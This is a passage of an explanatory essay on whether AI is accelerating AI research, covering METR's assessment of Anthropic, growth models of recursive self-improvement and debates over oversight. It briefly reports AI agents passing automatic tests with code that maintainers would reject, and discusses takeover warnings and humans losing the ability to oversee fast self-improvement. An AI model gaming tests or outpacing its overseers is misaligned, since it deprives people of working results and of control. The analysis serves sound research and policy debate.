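Eight times as much code could still imply a large uplift. In one common economic model, the uplift in research output equals the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of research, eight times as much code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, tried several standard models and got an uplift of more than two from all of them. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He assumed that a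 line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the first model gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make these estimates. The figures for code, uplift and AI-led research all come from Anthropic.

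The rate at which the models improve matters most for recursive self-improvement (RSI), and none of these measures it. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and three days to run. If AI makes the programming twelve times faster, the experiment takes about 3.2 days instead of five, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Even that doesn't guarantee faster progress, since the extra experiments may be less useful than the ones researchers would have chosen when each took two days to program.

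### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed outside estimate of that rate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

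Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a computer program or a language model can mark. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Going by benchmark scores alone, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

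METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

AI was mostly assisting people and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. AI could speed up research in this way without leading it.

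The finding was surprising because METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely. Progress tends to get harder and depends on growing amounts of compute, so another input would have had to grow remarkably fast to double the rate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

### How the index turns test scores into a rate

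Raw benchmark scores are a poor measure of speed, because a test becomes useless once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. The method comes from school testing. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. A typical formula is

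expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points better scores 73%, but going from thirty to forty points above the benchmark's difficulty raises the score only from 95% to 98%. A few faulty questions could hide that last gain, so an index needs a steady supply of harder tests. Anthropic's are running short. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how the index works, but METR warns that more and more of these tests are close to their maximum scores.

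To look for acceleration, researchers fit one straight line to scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 between the slopes implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

The points on this scale have no natural size, unlike metres or seconds. If three models released a year apart scored 100, 115 and 144, progress would have nearly doubled in the second year, from 15 points to 29. A different assumption about how difficulty is spread among the tasks might fit the same answers about as well but give the third model 132, so that progress hardly sped up, from 15 points to 17. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which assumption it used, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives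 fitted the data about equally well. He also points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the uncertainty from the assumption about difficulty or from the choice of which models to include.

Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to adding newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

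| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses other evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

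METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

The trend might also be a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was a sudden improvement and the rate was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, which would make some of the past year's progress a one-off gain. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are variants of public ones, because their dates match. If so,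 they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, other causes may explain it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn through extensive trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI coding agents were too weak then to have caused the acceleration. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by about the same amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that the same change in training methods, a year later, may be the cause.

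This would explain why progress in the industry's best models hasn't sped up twice. OpenAI pulled ahead after its acceleration, and Anthropic caught up after its own. It also means that a lasting doubling is weak evidence of AI's role, since OpenAI's faster rate lasted too. METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is for October 2026 and implies that AI's contribution has grown since late 2025. Public scores can't show that the cause changed while the rate stayed about the same, so this claim depends mainly on evidence from inside the company.

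An analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggests that much of the speed-up came from putting in money and other resources at a faster pace. The analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rebut this explanation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had data on staff numbers and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic's researchers didn't agree on AI's share.

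Employees' estimates of their own productivity are also inconclusive. In October, Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

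METR has reason to distrust such answers. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, and the same trial today would probably find a speedup, but people may still misjudge its size. In May 2026 METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

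The finding that there was an acceleration is therefore much more secure than the estimate that AI caused 80% of it. AI is a plausible cause, since researchers say it lets them run more experiments, but no published evidence separates its effect well from those of hiring, spending and new training methods.

### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't examine much of METR's reasoning. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any information that wasn't public, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic had no control over METR's conclusions, but METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

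That makes METR's independence more important than usual. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. But METR's criticism of the staff survey shows that it is willing to reject Anthropic's evidence in public.

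Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given away commercial secrets and made the risks worse by showing other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

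Both reasons for secrecy are believable, but the secrecy leaves the public dependent on Anthropic for information about its own acceleration, and Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR said that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

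The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's higher estimate six weeks later came partly from newer models, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters mostly because companies attach safety rules to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

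### Research without an answer key

METR's estimate concerns tasks that are easy to grade, while much of AI research is deciding what to try and judging whether a result means anything. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR names this as one way it could have overestimated the acceleration. METR also saw signs that the index sometimes understates growth in practical usefulness, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

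Even in programming, AI agents can pass a test without producing useful work. METR's *Notes* describe a check of code that agents wrote for a standard set of software problems. The people in charge of the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The result is from March 2026 and concerns earlier agents.

Answers to open research questions are even harder to grade. An AI agent might do all the engineering for a study and still reach a conclusion that an experienced researcher would reject. A person working with the agent could use the engineering and correct the conclusion. This may explain METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people.

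Naam doubts benchmark scores for a different reason. He compares the length of the tasks AI can complete in tests and at work, measured by how long each would take a person. In real work inside the companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours.

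Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap. Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that AI can take over tasks at a company that are as long as those it completes on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because an assistant that reliably handles ten-minute jobs could save a researcher hours every day.

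Counting discoveries is a way to measure progress without test scores or access to a company. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records cover results that people wanted, but they omit discoveries that companies keep secret, and a company has little reason to publish one that improved its next model.

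On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported evidence from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

In their October review, Sarma and colleagues say they would rather have companies report the relevant figures regularly. No company systematically discloses how much of its research it has automated, how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. METR's assessment provided some of this information for one company, though much of what METR learned remains secret.

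The review also found that no publicly known AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute to important parts of training without help. METR found no evidence that limits on compute, data or new algorithms would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, because it had changed its mind about these limits several times as it received more information.

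## Would machine self-improvement speed up or die out?

Suppose METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The better models might double the pace again, or the pace might fall back once researchers have used up the improvements that AI made easy. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

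### Doublings that take less time, or more

Imagine an AI system that does all the research on its successors and works twice as fast each time its capability doubles. The first doubling takes 12 months. If the second needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long, or nine months. If it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 1.25 times as long, or 15 months. The table continues both series.

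| Doubling | Each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Each needs 2.5 times the work of the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3rd | 6.8 months | 18.8 months |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 29.3 months |
| 10th | 0.9 months | 89.4 months |
| First ten together | 45 months | 33 years |

If each doubling of capability requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. At exactly twice the work, every doubling takes 12 months. At 2.5 times, capability keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

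The feedback gain is how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings about. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, doubling the research speed makes up for the extra difficulty of 1.7 more doublings, because 1.5^1.7 is about 2, so the gain is 1.7. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work, the gain is only 0.76. Progress speeds up if the gain is above one and slows down if it is below one, the same threshold as in Dickens and Flynn's loop for human ability.

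The accelerating series can't go on forever. Its thirtieth doubling would have to take about two hours, but training a large model takes weeks, and factories need much longer to make new chips. Ord calls the time for one round of self-improvement the generation time. He shows that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he expects any explosive period to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. That end might still come too late to be reassuring, since ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand.

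### The condition in growth models

Many models of recursive self-improvement (RSI) adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Ord's account of these models, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

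If AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so L doubles too. The feedback gain is then λ/β, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. In the example with 1.5 times the work, λ is 1 and β is 0.58, so the gain is about 1.7. If λ were only 0.5, perhaps because a thousand copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, the gain would fall to about 0.85 and progress would slow.

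Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number much like the one for an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing and ends up in the next model, and σ is how much harder the next gain is. Suppose a better model could make research 20% more productive, but a company can use only half of its ideas because it can't test them fast enough. If the next gain is 8% harder, R is 0.5 × 20 ÷ 8 = 1.25. If the company could use only 30% of the ideas, R would be 0.75. Slow testing can therefore stop a loop from accelerating even when the model is very good.

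In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. A company can therefore advance quickly while R is below one, and R can rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's doubling doesn't show whether Anthropic's R is above or below one.

Sharing improvements can also raise R. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 on its own, but gains 0.4 more from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1, so progress speeds up across the two, although neither could sustain it alone.

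In Burtsev's simulations, going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback so weak that R never reaches one, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tried. He chose these strengths as illustrations because nobody has measured them. In every simulation R ends below one because a single approach to AI eventually runs out of improvements, though a breakthrough could start the process again.

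### An estimate of today's feedback gain

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three of them:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

They put the return to research at one, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while companies roughly tripled their staff and the computing they used for experiments. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needed about twice the work of the last.

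They used data from Epoch AI to estimate how algorithms affect capability. The data imply that doubling a model's training compute, or the efficiency of its algorithms, adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep up with the growing difficulty, research productivity must roughly double with each 4.5-point gain, which works out to about 15% per point.

The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, scores 16 points lower, and had not been clearly shown to help engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which makes the feedback gain about 0.6. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required research productivity to rise about ninefold over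 those 16 points.

They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes labour, which is only part of research. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and each new point may now help researchers more than earlier ones did. In a METR note, Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

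Their estimate also leaves out slower feedback loops through the economy. Better models earn a company more money, which pays for more chips and data to train the next ones. These loops could push the total gain above one even if better software alone did not.

### Why progress might fade

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

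But the chip figures don't imply that a self-improving machine would slow down. Chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the speed of chip research, progress would have accelerated sharply. Acceleration looks less likely for AI software, because each doubling of its efficiency seems to have needed about twice as much work as the last.

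AI research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A company with a million artificial researchers and no extra chips might leave most of them waiting for results.

It is unclear whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour could largely replace compute, but it couldn't when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the best models.

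AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the cheaper stage could save at most another $0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it is limited by a part of the work that AI can't improve.

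The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these reasons in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that believers' predictions of rapid growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. He also points to tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, where performance improved at a roughly constant rate even though computing power grew exponentially.

The Epoch index has the same pattern, since each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points. But a constant gain in points can have a growing effect on research. If each point made research 20% more productive, Cunningham and colleagues' model would predict acceleration. Thorstad's examples show how much extra computing power improves performance, but not how much that improvement would help produce the next one.

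### Why progress might accelerate

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. This assumption rules out the steadily shrinking gains in the version of Chiang's IQ series that reaches a plateau. Chalmers's argument only needs the process to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people.

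Chalmers doubts that diminishing returns would stop the process soon. He argues that small differences in ability between people can lead to great differences in what they design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, to an average person. But this compares two people facing the same problems, so it doesn't show how much harder the problems become after each success, which is what Thorstad and Bloom's group worry about.

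Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tried in 2025 to replace this assumption with data on software. They concluded that once AI automated its own research, the feedback gain from better software alone could well be above one. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated the gain at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures rest heavily on judgement, and the range for the gain includes values at which progress would fade as well as values at which it would grow explosively.

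Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is compatible with the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden describe a future in which AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour. The 0.6 applies to a period when people still did much of the work. A self-improvement loop could therefore fade while AI only assists researchers but sustain itself once AI can replace them.

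Forethought's researchers also answer the compute objection. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and more capable researchers may choose better ones. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs. If future ones do too, a company that doesn't get more chips will eventually have algorithms it can't run at a large enough scale to benefit from, however little compute its small experiments need.

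### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

METR's November report found that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI is now the main reason, a finding that people on both sides of the debate can use. Ajeya Cotra accepts it and uses it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to estimate the labour uplift at Anthropic. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her estimate also depends on several assumptions.

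| Step | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From test scores to effective compute | The index rises in step with effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms | Effective compute grows about twice as fast |
| From effective compute to algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before | Algorithms improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 times |
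| From algorithms to labour | Labour and experimental compute matter equally, and each can partly replace the other | Researchers work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²) |
| From the start of the acceleration to today | Ideas run out faster when research goes faster, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace | About 10 times |

The second step is easy to check. If algorithms used to account for half of progress and compute for the other half, and compute still grows at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If algorithms accounted for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

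The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If algorithms and compute contribute equally, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, imply an initial labour uplift of about 2.6 or 25 times. The result also depends on what is assumed about labour and experimental compute. If labour accounts for only a third of research, speeding up algorithms two- to threefold requires a labour uplift of 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9. If labour can't make up for a lack of experiments, there may be no uplift large enough.

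Cotra calls her figure of ten very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The staff figure comes from informal polls, which are too weak for the match to add much support. Cotra's method also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so her result can't be evidence that it did.

She warns in her subtitle that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. A tenfold labour uplift doesn't by itself imply this. If labour and compute matter equally, it raises research productivity by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, well short of the ninefold rise that Cunningham and colleagues' model required over 16 points. Anthropic's newest models have gained more than 16 points. The loop could still be above the threshold now if most of the uplift came with the last few points, but an estimate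 of the total uplift can't show whether it did.

Her last step also supports the sceptics. If the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, the same amount of help from AI produces less and less progress.

### Naam and Patel

In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures, which use the generous fourfold uplift, imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. In their model, a gap as large as Naam's would mean that research productivity had risen only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points.

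Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites OpenAI data suggesting that AI could automate only short stretches of research. It adds that each advance took more compute and money than the last, and that there was no sign of overall progress accelerating. METR's assessment has since weakened that last point, at least for one company. It doesn't answer the others, because progress can speed up while each step becomes more expensive. The economists Garicano and Imas find that both have happened.

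Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, came to the opposite view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expects it by 2030. He had access to METR's assessment and Anthropic's figure for AI-led research. He also cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

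Spending on agents measures how much researchers use AI but not what they discover with it. OpenAI has said that coding agents' share of its research compute grew a hundredfold in six months. If the company's progress rose by much less than its use of AI, that would be evidence of diminishing returns, but no public data allow a clean comparison.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect known ideas. He grants that AI has been better at proving things than at asking new questions, but argues that AI companies need working improvements more than new theory. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's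 language models. A researcher he knows thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available.

A change to an AI model may raise one score without making the model more capable, whereas a proof checker can confirm an answer at once. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that AI research also has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are better than a single fixed test, but nobody has shown that improving on them would keep producing better researchers. In Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, for example, a large gain on an internal test brought hardly any gain on the public leaderboard.

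A shortage of training data could also slow the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material most easily in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Patel accepts that data matters, and a study he helped fund found that between 2019 and 2026, better data improved the first stage of training more than better network designs did. But he says these gains came mostly from better filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without experts in other fields. His reply is good for internet text, but weaker for skills that a model can learn only from slow feedback in the real world.

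Neither writer had a direct measurement of the feedback gain. Naam had better evidence about what AI could do in ordinary research, and Patel had newer evidence about how fast the best models were improving. Naam allows that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and Patel admits that he wouldn't have believed his own forecast a few months earlier.

### What acceleration would mean for oversight

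METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic. In the accelerating series above, the seventh doubling takes about nine weeks, so an equally long assessment that began at the same time would end after the system had been replaced. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would leave society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also gain a much greater advantage.

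Computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people may be unable to stay involved, even if the AI tries to help them, because the process could be too fast or the decisions too complex. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people would find it much harder to reject a superhuman system's advice about an even more capable successor.

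Some researchers hope to have AI make its successors safe. Conitzer thinks this help would be useful, but sees a contradiction in automating safety work completely. The people who build the automated safety researcher would be doing the last human safety work, and any mistake they made could carry over into everything that followed. He doubts they could do it well without a clearer idea of the dangers.

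Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. Ord lists possible restrictions, including compulsory pauses at set capability levels and monthly limits on capability increases. Either would require a reliable measure of capability, but METR's estimates of the recent acceleration varied widely depending on how it analysed the scores.

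Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 20 of 25 AI experts surveyed called the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk. After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz also wants more time, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

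Whether competitors would agree to wait depends on how they see the risk. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer models two parties that each choose whether to start RSI. A party that starts gains 1, but each start causes expected damage of r to both parties.

| Damage from RSI (r) | If both start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | The damage adds up | Both start, and both are better off |
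| 0.75 | The damage adds up | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 1.5 | The damage adds up | Neither starts |
| 1.5 | The damage is no greater than if one starts | Each does best by doing what the other does |

At 0.75, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. A party that starts alone gains 0.25, so it is tempted to start even if it knows the other will wait. An agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. In the last case, a party that starts alone loses 0.5 and would rather wait, but if it expects the other to start anyway, it may as well start too and collect the benefit. Penalties matter less there, because each party will wait if it is confident that the other is waiting.

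## Does the human record tell us what machines can do?

The growth models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, so many writers turn to human history, our longest record of intelligent beings improving what they can do. Chiang's argument also relies on that record, but he doesn't state the inference from people to machines. François Chollet had already defended that inference in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*.

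### Why a lone machine might achieve little

Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A gifted child born ten thousand years ago would probably have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Even today, he says, people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve all its hardest problems. He concludes that circumstances limit people more than their brains do.

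Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's claim that none of the billions of people who have ever lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. A scientist who makes a breakthrough relies on computers, colleagues, notes and mathematical notation. Chollet suggests that the scientist's own thinking may matter little more than one transistor on a chip. In his view, it is civilisation that improves itself, at a roughly linear pace. Physics, for example, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He expects superhuman AI to contribute to this process without speeding it up much.

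Chiang makes a similar point about an AI as capable as a human programmer but a hundred times faster. In a passage quoted in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, he compares running it for a year to locking someone in a room for a hundred years with a single programming task. He expects little to come of it, because scientists build on one another's work.

More programs would help, but Chiang thinks it would take a great many. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so developers might need several thousand human-level programs to get one that could. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries discusses another of Chiang's examples, the Manhattan Project, which drew on the combined populations of the United States and Europe. Chiang says it might take close to eight billion programs to match the innovation of the whole human race.

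### Collective brains

Research on cultural evolution supports part of this. In 2016 Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued that societies and social networks act as "collective brains". *Animal and human innovation* summarises their claims that social learning has driven human inventiveness and that inventions don't depend on unusually gifted people or on understanding why something works. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, large advances usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas.

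Maxime Derex and colleagues showed in 2019 how a group can improve something that none of its members understand. People took turns moving weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each could see the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster over chains of five people, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the earlier ones.

Henrich had proposed a model in 2004 of why the size of a group might matter. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but learners vary by an amount β, and occasionally one surpasses the teacher. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

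Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If α is seven times β, a group of about 616 learners can just maintain the skill. A smaller group gradually loses it and a larger one improves it. A harder skill, with α nine times β, needs about 4,500 learners.

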